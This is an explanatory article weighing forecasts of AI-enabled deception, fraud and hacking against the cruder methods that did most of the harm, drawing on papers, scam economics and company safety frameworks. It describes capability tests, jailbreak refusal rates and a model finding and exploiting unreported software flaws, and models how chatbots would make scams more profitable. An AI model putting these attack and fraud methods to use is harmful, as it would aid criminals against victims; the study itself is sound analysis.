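# When predicted high-tech AI threats were overtaken by low-tech alternatives

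## What was predicted, and what counts as low-tech

Since about 2018, researchers, AI companies and governments have warned that artificial intelligence (AI) would give criminals and hostile states new ways to deceive, steal and break into computers. They expected forged videos of politicians that could swing an election, fraud tailored to each victim by software, and programs that hack without a human operator. For years, older methods such as falsely captioned real footage, scripted scam calls and stolen passwords did more of the damage. By 2026, some attackers were also using AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out many steps with little or no human direction, to do most of the work of a break-in. Researchers and officials disagree about what this history means for judging AI's dangers.

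In this debate, a low-tech method is a way of deceiving, stealing or breaking in that needs no AI. The term describes the tools, not the skill of the people using them. A con artist may need great skill to keep a victim on the phone for three hours, but the method is still low-tech because it doesn't require AI.

### The forecasts of 2018 to 2020

The broadest early forecast, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), grew out of a workshop at the University of Oxford in February 2017. It covered only AI that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years. It predicted that AI would make familiar attacks cheaper, so that more people could carry them out, more often and against more targets. It also predicted new attacks, such as imitating a particular person's voice, and a general shift towards attacks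 that are more effective, better aimed and harder to trace.

The reasoning behind the prediction is easiest to follow for phishing, where an attacker poses as a trustworthy sender to extract money or information. Generic phishing is profitable despite a very low success rate because the attacker can send it in bulk. Spear phishing, where the attacker researches the victim and tailors the message, works better but takes skilled labour. Automating the research and writing would let attackers send these more effective messages in bulk. The security firm ZeroFox had already demonstrated a system that wrote tweets to match a user's interests and drew a high rate of clicks.

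Brundage and colleagues hedged these forecasts, which affects how they should be scored now. They made the forecasts conditional on defenders failing to prepare, and offered their scenarios as illustrations that might never happen. In one, a gang uses AI to find new software flaws and extorts 300 euros each from tens of millions of people. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented AI-based attack, and warned that investigators might struggle to distinguish one from an attack that used human labour or simple automation. They also acknowledged that propaganda can be produced without AI.

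Public alarm focused on forged video. A deepfake is audio, an image or a video made or altered with machine learning (software that learns a task from examples) so that a real person seems to say or do something. Amateur face-swaps became widely known in November 2017, and pornographers were among the first to adopt them. Habgood-Coote recounts in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* that within a year, commentators were writing about an "infopocalypse" and the collapse of reality.

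In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron (2019) made the fullest legal case for alarm. They argued that a dangerous technology spreads slowly when it depends on something scarce and tangible, as nuclear weapons depend on plutonium. Deepfakes depend only on know-how, so almost anyone would be able to make them. They imagined a forged video of a candidate appearing the day before an election. They also described a second harm, the "liar's dividend", in which a guilty person dismisses a genuine recording because people know that video is easy to forge. Yet their article opens with a crude fake. In 2018 someone doctored a picture of Emma González, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, so that she seemed to tear up the US Constitution instead of a shooting target. Many people believed the fake, even though it was poor and the original was easy to find. Chesney and Citron took the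 episode as a warning of worse to come, but it could equally be evidence that such fakes never needed to be of high quality to work.

Adam Schiff, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee's hearing *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019), was worried about the 2020 election. He said a state-backed forger might show a candidate taking a bribe, or a troll farm might flood social media with machine-written stories. Jack Clark, then policy director of the AI company OpenAI, was more measured and said AI was accelerating an old problem, not causing it. Citron, also a witness, described harm that had already happened to the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub. After Ayyub published an article in April 2018, people spread deepfake sex videos of her, along with her home address, and she withdrew from online platforms for several months. Deepfakes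 were already hurting individuals, but their effect on elections was still conjecture. Advisers to the UK government similarly reported in 2019 that they had yet to see a convincing deepfake of a politician, but that plainly doctored pornographic ones were already distressing the people in them.

OpenAI raised the same worry about text. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web pages, but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four feared misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation online, automated abuse or fakery on social media, and automated spam and phishing. The company called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, criticized OpenAI that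 month for hinting at danger without backing it up.

OpenAI then used a staged release, in which a developer publishes a system in steps and looks for misuse between them. It released four sizes of GPT-2 over nine months, from 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to 1.5 billion. This method works only if nobody leaks the system first. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) cites the counterexample of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose model files leaked 12 days after its developer first offered hosted access.

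In November 2019 OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It did have evidence that misuse was possible, because researchers at the Middlebury Institute had adapted GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI added that it could not know of every threat. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual process to MIT Technology Review but questioned whether it had warranted "all the fanfare". The months before the release provide little evidence for either side about how people would have used the largest model, because it was not yet public.

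The month of the GPT-2 announcement, 31 people from universities, business, police and government met for a workshop that the Dawes Centre for Future Crime at University College London helped to organise. Their task was to rank the crimes that AI might enable over the next 15 years. They rated each on harm to victims, profit to the criminal, achievability and difficulty of defeat. The organisers then combined the ratings:

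severity = min(achievability + difficulty of defeat, harm + profit)

Because the ranking used the smaller of the two sums, a crime ranked high only if it was both likely to succeed and damaging. The results, published in 2020, put audio and video impersonation first among 18 categories, with high scores on all four scales. Tailored phishing and AI-written fake news were among the six crimes of greatest concern, and AI-driven hacking was in the middle band. None of the four scales measured how much worse the AI version of a crime would be than the version criminals already practised. For instance, large-scale AI blackmail made the top six, although the organisers noted that a crude form without AI was already common, in which emails falsely claim that the sender has compromising footage of the recipient.

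### From deepfakes to cheap fakes

In *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, a 2019 report for the research institute Data & Society, Britt Paris and Joan Donovan coined the term "cheap fake" for misleading media made without machine learning. The techniques include slowing or speeding up footage, using lookalikes, editing in Photoshop and relabelling a video of one event as another. The report places cheap fakes and deepfakes on one spectrum. Deepfakes are at one end because they needed the most computing and were the least accessible to the public, and fakes that need cheap software or none are at the other. A fake's place on the spectrum depends on how it is made and does not indicate how many people it will fool.

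The standard example dates from the same year. On 22 May 2019 Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, spoke at the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. Someone slowed the footage to 75 per cent of its original speed so that she seemed to slur her words, Harwell (2019) reported in *‘Sexist’ videos edited to make Nancy Pelosi look drunk go viral*. A Facebook page called Politics WatchDog posted a clip of about three minutes, according to Valverde (2019) in *Viral video of Nancy Pelosi slowed down her speech*. Axios' *Altered Pelosi video spreading on social media* (2019) reported tens of thousands of views the day after the speech. Three weeks later Schiff told his committee that the video had drawn millions of views within 48 hours.

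The trick was easy to expose because news organisations had clips of the same speech at normal speed. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, confirmed at once that the video had been slowed. YouTube removed it, while Facebook labelled it false and limited its spread. The episode is good evidence that a fake can spread widely even when it is made without AI and does not withstand inspection. It is weaker evidence of harm, since view counts do not measure how many viewers believed the clip or thought worse of Pelosi afterwards.

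The predicted deepfakes were largely absent from the 2020 election. Media Manipulation Casebook's *Cheap fake* cites reporting by the US broadcaster NPR that cheap fakes were effective enough to keep deepfakes out. That explanation is plausible, but the absence alone does not prove it, because forgers might also have lacked the skill to make deepfakes or feared exposure.

### Threat models and capability tests

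A threat model describes who might do harm, to whom, by what steps and with what means. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman and colleagues (2019) built one for GPT-2. They sorted possible abusers into three tiers by skill and resources, and judged the threat from the least skilled to be less immediate than OpenAI had thought.

A capability-centred threat model assumes that how much harm an AI system causes depends mainly on what it can do. OpenAI leaned toward this view in its original case for withholding GPT-2. Because the model could write convincing text, the company expected people to use it for deception at scale. This kind of threat model pairs naturally with dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm. The Middlebury work on propaganda was an early example. AI companies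 now run these tests under safety frameworks, their published rules on which capabilities they test for and what they do when a model has them.

Whether a capability turns into harm depends on the rest of the attack. The bottleneck is the step that limits how much harm an attack does, so improving other steps changes little. Realism was not the bottleneck for the Pelosi video, and a flawless deepfake of the same scene might have gained its makers little. Safeguards, meaning any measures by a developer, platform or government that make misuse harder, can create a bottleneck where none existed. A record of everyday scams and hoaxes is a poor guide to tail risk, the risk of a rare event so severe that it could outweigh all the ordinary harm.

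### Three claims that need different evidence

People who say that low-tech threats "overtook" the predicted ones may mean that crude methods did more harm in total, that AI added little to what attackers could already do, or that things will stay this way. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the other two.

Testing the claim about totals requires a count of harm by method, in a common unit such as money lost or systems breached, and a reliable record of whether the attacker used AI. That record is hard to get because, as Brundage and colleagues noted, the victim of a fraudulent email usually cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote it.

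The claim about what AI added concerns marginal risk, the harm an AI system adds beyond what the same people could do with existing tools. Total harm does not measure this. Suppose fraudsters steal $100 million a year without AI, and AI then brings them another $40 million from people they could not have reached before. Low-tech fraud still does most of the harm, but AI has added a lot. Suppose instead that the total stays at $100 million, but $60 million of it now involves a chatbot that replaced a human scriptwriter. AI is then involved in most of the harm without having added to it. Telling these cases apart requires comparing similar attackers with and without AI, or doing a careful before-and-after study. OpenAI's published findings on GPT-2 lacked such a baseline. Readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next smaller model, but the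 comparison did not include text written by human propagandists.

The claim about the future is a forecast, so a count of past harm is not enough to support it. Supporting it also requires a reason why the bottleneck lies somewhere AI will not reach, and trends that point the same way. Tim Hwang, who assessed deepfakes for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, granted that cruder fakes are sometimes just as effective, but he expected tailored deepfakes from technically sophisticated groups to become the greater threat over time. The forecasts also covered different periods. Schiff's fears were tied to an election date, Brundage and colleagues looked five years ahead, to 2023, and the London workshop's horizon runs to 2034.

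### Where simple uses of AI belong

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether to count harm as low-tech when people do it with simple, widely available AI tools, often as a small part of an old scheme. These cases fall between harm that involves no AI and harm that needs advanced AI.

| | Deception | Theft | Break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Slowed or miscaptioned video | Scripted phone call | Stolen password |
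| Simple use of AI | Crude face-swap from a free app | Scam message translated by a chatbot | Phishing email drafted by a chatbot |
| Advanced AI | Tailored deepfake that experts struggle to expose | Live imitation of a relative on a video call | AI agent that runs most of the intrusion |

The middle row is not strictly low-tech, because it uses AI. But a sceptic can fairly count an AI-translated scam with the old methods, since it is still the same scam. A defender of the forecasts can reply that Brundage and colleagues predicted cheaper versions of familiar attacks. Ayyub's case also belongs in this row, because the AI was essential to the abuse even though the technique needed no great sophistication. Counting the whole row as either low-tech or a predicted AI threat can decide the argument before anyone has looked at the evidence.

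Loose definitions make this worse. Habgood-Coote uses "deepfake" for any video produced by both a recording device and a deep learning system, and accepts that a photograph from a camera with AI autofocus would also count. Counting fakes by tool can also mislead about their purpose. Researchers analysed deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election for Tech Policy Press. They classed 78.3 per cent as unrealistic, and found that newer tools were no more likely than traditional editing to be used for deliberately deceptive ones.

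The boundary between simple and advanced also moves. In 2018, voice imitation was a research topic with a few commercial pioneers, and it has since become an ordinary consumer product. A scam call that uses a cloned voice may therefore be simple when the crime happens, even though it was advanced when the forecast was made. It is fairer to judge forecasters by what counted as advanced at the time of the forecast, but a bank deciding what to defend against needs to know what criminals can obtain today.

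## The view that attackers rarely lack capability

One explanation for this history is that attackers already had all the capability they could use. People who hold this view accept that AI can clone a voice or write a good phishing email. But they argue that propagandists are limited mainly by the difficulty of reaching people and changing their minds, and criminals by the difficulty of running a business and turning stolen access into money. If they are right, better AI would do little to change the reasons crude methods won.

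### Propagandists and the shortage of attention

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made this case for elections. In their view, generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video) makes false content cheaper to create but no cheaper to distribute, and distribution is the bottleneck. To check whether AI had supplied anything scarce, they took every deceptive item in a database of AI use in the 2024 elections and estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. The cost never exceeded a few hundred dollars. Some effective edits cost even less. Someone made the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi appear to predict victory for his opponent, Narendra Modi, by cutting the word "not" out of a real video.

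In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that misleading AI content can affect an election only if it exists, reaches people, holds their attention, and then persuades them. They call attention the main bottleneck, because voters already face more messages than they can take in. More false content makes a difference only if there is unmet demand for it, and the internet already holds plenty that almost nobody looks at. Simon and Altay made a similar argument in 2023 with the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, before most of the elections that would test it.

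On this account, people who consume a lot of misinformation do so because they look for it, not because they have special access to it. Kapoor and Narayanan add that successful campaigns target people who already agree with the message, who are less sceptical and sometimes knowingly pass on a false claim. *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election* (Schneier, 2025) describes sharing as a way to show friends that you are on the same team, which makes the truth of the item secondary. A slowed-down clip is good enough for that purpose. Realism also adds little credibility when nobody trusts the source. Simon and Altay point out that a poor phone video shared by the BBC will have much more impact than a high-quality one from a typical social media user, because people trust the BBC to authenticate it.

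The same reasoning applies to messages that AI tailors to each voter. A campaign still has to pay to show them to people, and even well-funded professionals get little for their money. Simon and Altay cite a meta-analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Conversations with chatbots have changed people's opinions in experiments, on subjects from vaccines to conspiracy theories, but the researchers paid people to take part. It is unclear whether voters would sit through one unpaid.

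The argument about demand is stronger than the one about distribution, because AI can also help with distribution by running the fake accounts that push a message into people's feeds. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) studied how online criminals use AI and found the main effects in areas like social media bots and manipulating search rankings, which are both ways of getting attention. The estimate of a few hundred dollars per fake also leaves out time and risk, since a forger who hires a voice actor has to wait for the recording and trust the actor to keep quiet.

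Kapoor and Narayanan think the demand argument fits best in polarised countries with close races, where voters already get all the messages they want from the parties. Simon and Altay allow that AI content could matter more where little other information circulates. They also concede that once a convincing deepfake takes minutes to make, many propagandists may see little reason to settle for cheap fakes. If so, deepfakes would outnumber low-tech fakes, but that wouldn't refute the view unless the deepfakes also persuaded more people.

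Kapoor and Narayanan leave scams out of their argument. They accept that a more sophisticated video could make a scam more convincing, so the claim that capability matters little in crime needs other support.

### Criminals as small businesses

In April 2020 a 17-year-old schoolboy in Lincolnshire, England, set up a fake copy of a gift-voucher website and bought Google adverts so that it appeared above the real one. He made £6,000 in a week. Police later found 12,000 credit card numbers on his computer, and his 197 PayPal accounts had received £323,000. The police and the judge called the fraud sophisticated. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, call it run-of-the-mill, because copying a website is fairly trivial and buying adverts is normal business practice.

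Collier and Clayton argue that almost everyone involved in a cybercrime has a reason to exaggerate the skill behind it. Victims want to look blameless, police want to explain why they catch so few offenders, and security companies have products to sell. When hackers stole customer data from the British internet provider TalkTalk in 2015, the company called them "very smart". The hackers turned out to include teenagers using SQL injection, a way of slipping database commands into a website's input that had been around since before they were born. Collier and Clayton accept that brilliant attacks happen, and cite Stuxnet, the malicious software that disrupted Iran's nuclear programme, as an example. But very few offenders can invent new methods, and the others mostly learn the skills of running a small business, such as marketing and dealing with customers.

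Most offenders have no need to invent anything because they can buy it. Hughes and colleagues trace how this came about. In the 1980s and early 1990s a small number of enthusiasts built their own tools. Programmers later began to sell tools, but buyers found them hard to use and needed help. Eventually the sellers found it more profitable to run the tools themselves and charge for the service. A criminal can now buy access to a company's network from one group and rent a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, from another. Lusthaus (2025) describes an industry of coders, managers and street criminals who trade in online marketplaces, with some groups organised much like firms. One such group, DarkSide, carried out the 2021 ransomware attack on the US company Colonial Pipeline. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.)

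In a market like this, a chatbot that writes code has to compete with scripts that already work and with forums where newcomers learn to hack. Hughes and colleagues argue that newcomers value the friendships and sense of belonging as much as the knowledge, so an AI tutor can replace only part of what draws them to the forums.

Taking money out of a bank account is often harder than breaking into it. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, uses the example of stolen bank passwords. Thieves can collect passwords in bulk, but banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. So the thief needs a money mule, someone who receives the stolen money, often unwittingly, and sends it on in a way that can't be reversed. A mule can make one or two transfers before the payments start to bounce. The supply of mules therefore limits what thieves can earn, and stealing twice as many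 passwords doesn't double their income. Herley thinks this explains reports that stolen credentials sell for fractions of a penny on the dollar.

Cashing out is a real constraint, but it has probably loosened since then, and not because of AI. Collier and Clayton report that beginners now routinely launder money through cryptocurrency, which would have taken real technical ability ten or twenty years earlier.

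Much of the remaining work is dull. *Crime is boring* describes people burning out on the upkeep of criminal infrastructure and withdrawing their services. Hughes and colleagues name the "boring" work of administration, cashing out and customer management as a key barrier to growth. This helps the sceptics less than it seems to, because businesses are buying AI for this sort of work, and Hughes and colleagues expect criminals to pick up the same products. An AI system might help a gang a great deal by answering its messages, even if it could never find a new software flaw.

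### The six stages of a criminal innovation

To work out where AI might make a difference, Hughes and colleagues use a model from Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, in *Silicon den*, who treat cybercrime as a form of entrepreneurship. The model has six stages. The theft of bank passwords can illustrate each of them:

1. Preconditions make the crime possible. Customers had to start banking online before anyone could steal their passwords.
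2. Barriers to entry, such as missing skills or resources, keep people out. Ready-made copies of bank websites lower this barrier.
3. Pathways to scale let a criminal grow beyond the first experiments, for instance by sending the same email to a million people.
4. Bottlenecks hold that growth back, as the shortage of mules does here.
5. Defenders are absent or ineffective. The crime spreads for as long as banks are slow to notice and reverse the transfers.
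6. Saturation sets a hard limit, because rival gangs end up competing for the same mules and victims.

If AI helps thousands of beginners overcome the barriers to entry, but they all still need money mules, the main result may be that mules can charge more.

The model also helps explain why criminals are slow to adopt new technology. On the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, Anderson and his co-authors compare cybercriminals to people running a tech startup on the finances of an ice-cream stall. A gang can't raise venture capital or sell shares, so it has to fund experiments from its profits. Hughes and colleagues distrust laboratory demonstrations as a guide to what criminals will do, because criminals have little incentive to replace a cheap script that works. They cite Rowhammer, a highly complex attack on computer memory that researchers have studied closely and criminals have largely ignored.

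Hughes and colleagues describe two possible futures. In the milder one, "vibercrime", chatbots save labour and bring in more beginners, but the structure of the cybercrime business stays the same. In the more disruptive one, the "Stand-Alone Complex", AI agents do so much of the work that one person can buy a software package equivalent to a whole gang. They found little sign of the second in criminal forum posts up to December 2025.

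That evidence covers only some attackers. Hughes and colleagues studied the cybercrime underground and set aside serious organised crime and governments. State security services have research budgets, so the comparison with an ice-cream stall does not fit them. Many also do not need to turn what they steal into money. Herley confines his argument to attackers who want money, and notes that someone who wants a file or a celebrity's password has often succeeded as soon as he gets in. For a spy, the technical steps may well be the bottleneck.

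### Why a scammer might prefer a bad email

*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) gives the most exact version of the economic argument. The scam emails promise a share of a hidden fortune to anyone who helps move it. In one online catalogue of them, 51 per cent mentioned Nigeria and another 34 per cent mentioned some other West African country. Herley doesn't think the senders are stupid, because the fraud takes inventiveness and skill in manipulation. Yet mentioning Nigeria looks like a mistake, since many people associate the country with this scam.

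His answer is that the first email costs the scammer almost nothing to send, but each reply takes work, because a person then has to carry on the conversation, sometimes by phone. Most people who reply to a plausible email will realize it is a scam and back out before they pay. An absurd email puts them off at the start, so the people who do reply are unusually likely to pay.

The scammer's expected return is:

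Return = N × (d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C)

Here N is the number of people who receive the email, and d is the share of them the scammer could defraud, whom Herley calls viable. The share of viable people who reply is t, and the share of non-viable people who reply is f. G is the net gain from each victim, and C is the cost of handling a fruitless reply.

In an invented example, a scammer emails a million people, one in 10,000 of whom would fall for the scam. Each victim yields $2,000 and each fruitless reply costs $20. Herley also uses $20 in an example, and guesses that one person in 10,000, or fewer, would fall for the scam. A polished email draws replies from 80 per cent of potential victims and 1 per cent of everyone else, while a crude one draws replies from 40 per cent and 0.05 per cent.

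| | Victims | Fruitless replies | Return if each costs $20 | Return if each costs $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished email | 80 | About 10,000 | −$40,000 | $155,000 |
| Crude email | 40 | About 500 | $70,000 | $80,000 |

The polished email attracts twice as many victims as the crude one but still loses money. It brings in an extra $80,000 from victims, but also about 9,500 more fruitless replies, which cost $190,000 to handle at $20 each. If a chatbot handles the conversations for $0.50 each, those extra replies cost less than $5,000 and the polished email becomes more profitable than the crude one. This holds whenever the cost per reply is below about $8.40, which is $80,000 divided by 9,500.

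Herley's general rule is that a scammer should make the email more inviting for as long as

(extra share of viable people) ÷ (extra share of others) > ((1 − d) ÷ d) × (C ÷ G)

Switching from the crude email to the polished one raises the reply rate by 40 percentage points among viable people and 0.95 points among everyone else, a ratio of about 42. If each reply costs $20 to handle, the right-hand side of the rule is about 100, so the switch doesn't pay. At $0.50 a reply, it is 2.5, so the switch pays. The result at $20 depends heavily on victims being rare. If one person in 1,000 were viable, the polished email would earn about $1.4 million at that cost, compared with about $790,000 for the crude one.

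Lack of capital makes scammers more cautious still. In one of Herley's examples, a scammer starts with $10,000, spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average. He has a 60 per cent chance of running out of money before he finds his first victim. In another example, a population of 200 million includes 2,000 people who would each repay an attack a hundred times over, yet the most profitable strategy reaches only 80 of them. The attacker can't find the other 1,920 without wasting too much effort on everyone else.

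A crude email can therefore be the rational choice, but scammers may not have chosen it for that reason. Someone who copied a template that had worked before would send the same message.

Herley published the model ten years before ChatGPT, when each of these conversations needed a person. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* he classes spear phishing as "non-scalable" because reaching twice as many people costs about twice as much. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to remove that limit. The two sides therefore agree on much of how fraud works, but disagree about whether the cost of labour is what holds it back and how soon AI will be good enough to replace that labour.

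In the example, the AI would not have to be very good. If a chatbot cost $0.50 a conversation and defrauded only half as many of the viable people as a human would, the polished email would still earn about $75,000, slightly more than the crude email earned with a human answering the replies.

Cheap conversation would also weaken Herley's proposed defence of wasting scammers' time with plausible fake replies. If each reply costs the scammer $20 to handle, 3,500 decoys would wipe out the crude email's profit. At $0.50 a reply, it would take about 310,000 decoys to wipe out the polished email's profit.

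Making conversation cheaper does not, however, give a gang more ways to collect the money. A shortage of ways to collect may matter less in the classic Nigerian scam, where victims send the money themselves, than it does with stolen passwords. But if a gang can collect from only 40 victims per campaign, the crude email would again earn more than the polished one, about $80,000 compared with $75,000, even with a chatbot handling replies at $0.50 each.

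## The view that the low-tech lead is temporary

A shortage of money mules or of voters' attention may have held attackers back so far, but a more capable AI system could get round some of those limits. This is partly why AI companies' safety teams, government AI security institutes and many researchers who study catastrophic risk still focus their threat models on capability. They can accept that crude methods did most of the damage in the past, but they doubt that past attacks are much of a guide to models attackers have not used yet, or to disasters too rare to show up in a few years of records.

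### From a capability to a release decision

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) sets out the reasoning. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. General-purpose models pick up abilities that their developers neither intended nor foresaw, so the paper argues that someone has to look for the dangerous ones before release. It proposes testing whether a model could cause extreme harm and, separately, whether it would tend to do so (an "alignment evaluation"). Extreme harm means something on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a war between states.

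As a rule of thumb, Shevlane and his co-authors would treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developer's intentions. The rule leaves out the question sceptics care about most, whether anyone would succeed in misusing the model. That makes sense for a developer assessing a model before release, when there is no record of misuse to consult. It is also a very cautious assumption. Shevlane and his co-authors acknowledge that harm on this scale is hard to cause, and that even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail.

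They also warn against trusting the tests too much. GPT-3 had been out for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it perform much better. Because tests can miss abilities in this way, a test that finds a dangerous ability is stronger evidence than one that finds none.

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these frameworks. In outline, a company names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold, tests its models against it, and requires safeguards before releasing a model that has crossed it.

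OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for hacking. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one.

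Astra was the first model to reach Critical, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company made that decision. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened web browser, and it built an attack that ran commands on the host computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

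OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. When testers tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden hacking, it refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. The company released it on 3 September 2026, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), but initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was by then rewriting the framework because its models were reaching levels that it had mostly defined in 2023.

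A company that tests its models only occasionally could miss when one reaches the critical level. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) therefore adds an "alert threshold", designed to flag a model that might reach that level before the next full assessment. Google also considers past misuse when deciding how strong safeguards must be, so lighter ones may be enough if data suggest that few people try to misuse models at a given level. The historical record thus matters in this approach mainly after a model has reached a threshold.

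### Attackers adopt new tools late

Last year's crimes mostly reflect tools that attackers had already had time to learn. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) measures this delay in discussion of fraud on Dread, an underground forum. It sorts the discussion by stage of the crime, from building capability to carrying out the fraud and extracting the proceeds. In the 58 months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, nobody mentioned AI in connection with the last two stages. The first mentions came 18 months after the release for execution and 27 months after it for extraction, so a check of those stages at the end of 2023 would have found no mention of AI.

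The same study gives little support to people who expect a surge. Even with later data included, execution and extraction together had only 8 mentions of AI among more than 1,000 events. This is good evidence that adoption is slow, but not that heavy use will follow. Forum posts are also an imperfect guide, since criminals may use a tool without discussing it.

Attackers have practical reasons to delay adopting new AI capabilities. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that attackers adopt an AI tool if it cuts their costs, is easy to use, and leaves them at least as likely to get past defences. A new capability may meet none of these conditions until someone builds it into a usable tool. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) predicts that only highly capable groups will exploit the newest models early, and that ordinary criminals will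 follow later, using services that generate phishing kits or adapt published attacks. Because many offenders rent their tools, one seller's improvement could reach many of them at once.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) calls limited uptake "an unstable equilibrium". It notes that early phishing kits made money despite being unreliable, and predicts that attackers will adopt AI agents as costs fall. However, it draws its examples from tools that succeeded, and criminals have largely ignored others, such as Rowhammer.

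Investigators may also be slow to notice adoption. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that developers increasingly report attackers, some linked to governments, using their models. But investigators can rarely say with confidence from incident reports that AI was responsible for a trend. Hughes and colleagues found that AI mostly helped already skilled people with chores such as checking code for errors, but their evidence stops at the end of 2025, before the attacks that AI agents carried out in 2026.

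If adoption is slow, defenders can use the time to prepare. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability appearing in the most advanced models and becoming widely available, when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, applies the idea to models that find software flaws, arguing that restricting access to these models gives defenders a head start on fixing the flaws. The buffer is probably the best practical reason for testing a capability that no criminal has used, because it is of little use if nobody knows what the most advanced models can do.

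### Improvements that matter only past a threshold

AI can improve steadily for years without visibly affecting crime. Suppose an AI agent has to complete 20 steps to break into a company, and one failure ends the attack. If it gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, it succeeds in about 12 per cent of its attempts (0.9²⁰). At 95 per cent per step it succeeds 36 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent it succeeds 82 per cent of the time. An agent that scores only slightly better on a test of single steps may therefore be several times more useful to a criminal.

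The threshold depends on the circumstances. If the agent can safely retry each failed step once, and the second try is as likely to work as the first, 90 per cent reliability per step becomes 99 per cent. If a failed step alerts the defenders, the agent may not get a second try. This makes it hard for a company to say in advance what test score should worry it.

Speed can work in the same way. Surnow reports in *Who Pays?* that the time between the public disclosure of a software flaw and its use as a weapon fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. A fall to two months would have changed little for a business that installs security updates once a month, but a fall to 1.5 days leaves it exposed for most of the month. Surnow doesn't separate AI's share of the fall from other causes.

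*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, illustrates the general idea with a ladder leading to a gate. Every attacker starts with some rungs, AI adds a few more, and a gap may remain below the gate. Extra rungs do no harm until the ladder is long enough. By this analogy, harm could stay flat through several generations of AI models and then jump.

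The argument that the low-tech lead is temporary is weak if criminals are held back by a lack of money mules, because a model that hacks better won't help them find any. The argument is more convincing for spies and saboteurs, who don't need mules.

### Rare disasters and ordinary years

Counts of past harm are least informative about disasters that happen rarely. Suppose that crude crime costs $20 billion every year, and that each year there is also a 1 per cent chance of an AI-enabled disaster costing $3 trillion. (All these figures are invented.)

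| | Crude crime | Rare disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in any year | 100% | 1% |
| Cost when it happens | $20 billion | $3 trillion |
| Expected cost per year | $20 billion | $30 billion |
| Most likely total over ten years | $200 billion | $0 |

The disaster is the larger threat on average, because a 1 per cent annual chance of losing $3 trillion is an expected loss of $30 billion a year. But the chance of getting through ten years without a disaster is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. A ranking of the two threats by ten years of recorded losses would therefore put crude crime first about nine times out of ten, with no losses recorded for the disaster.

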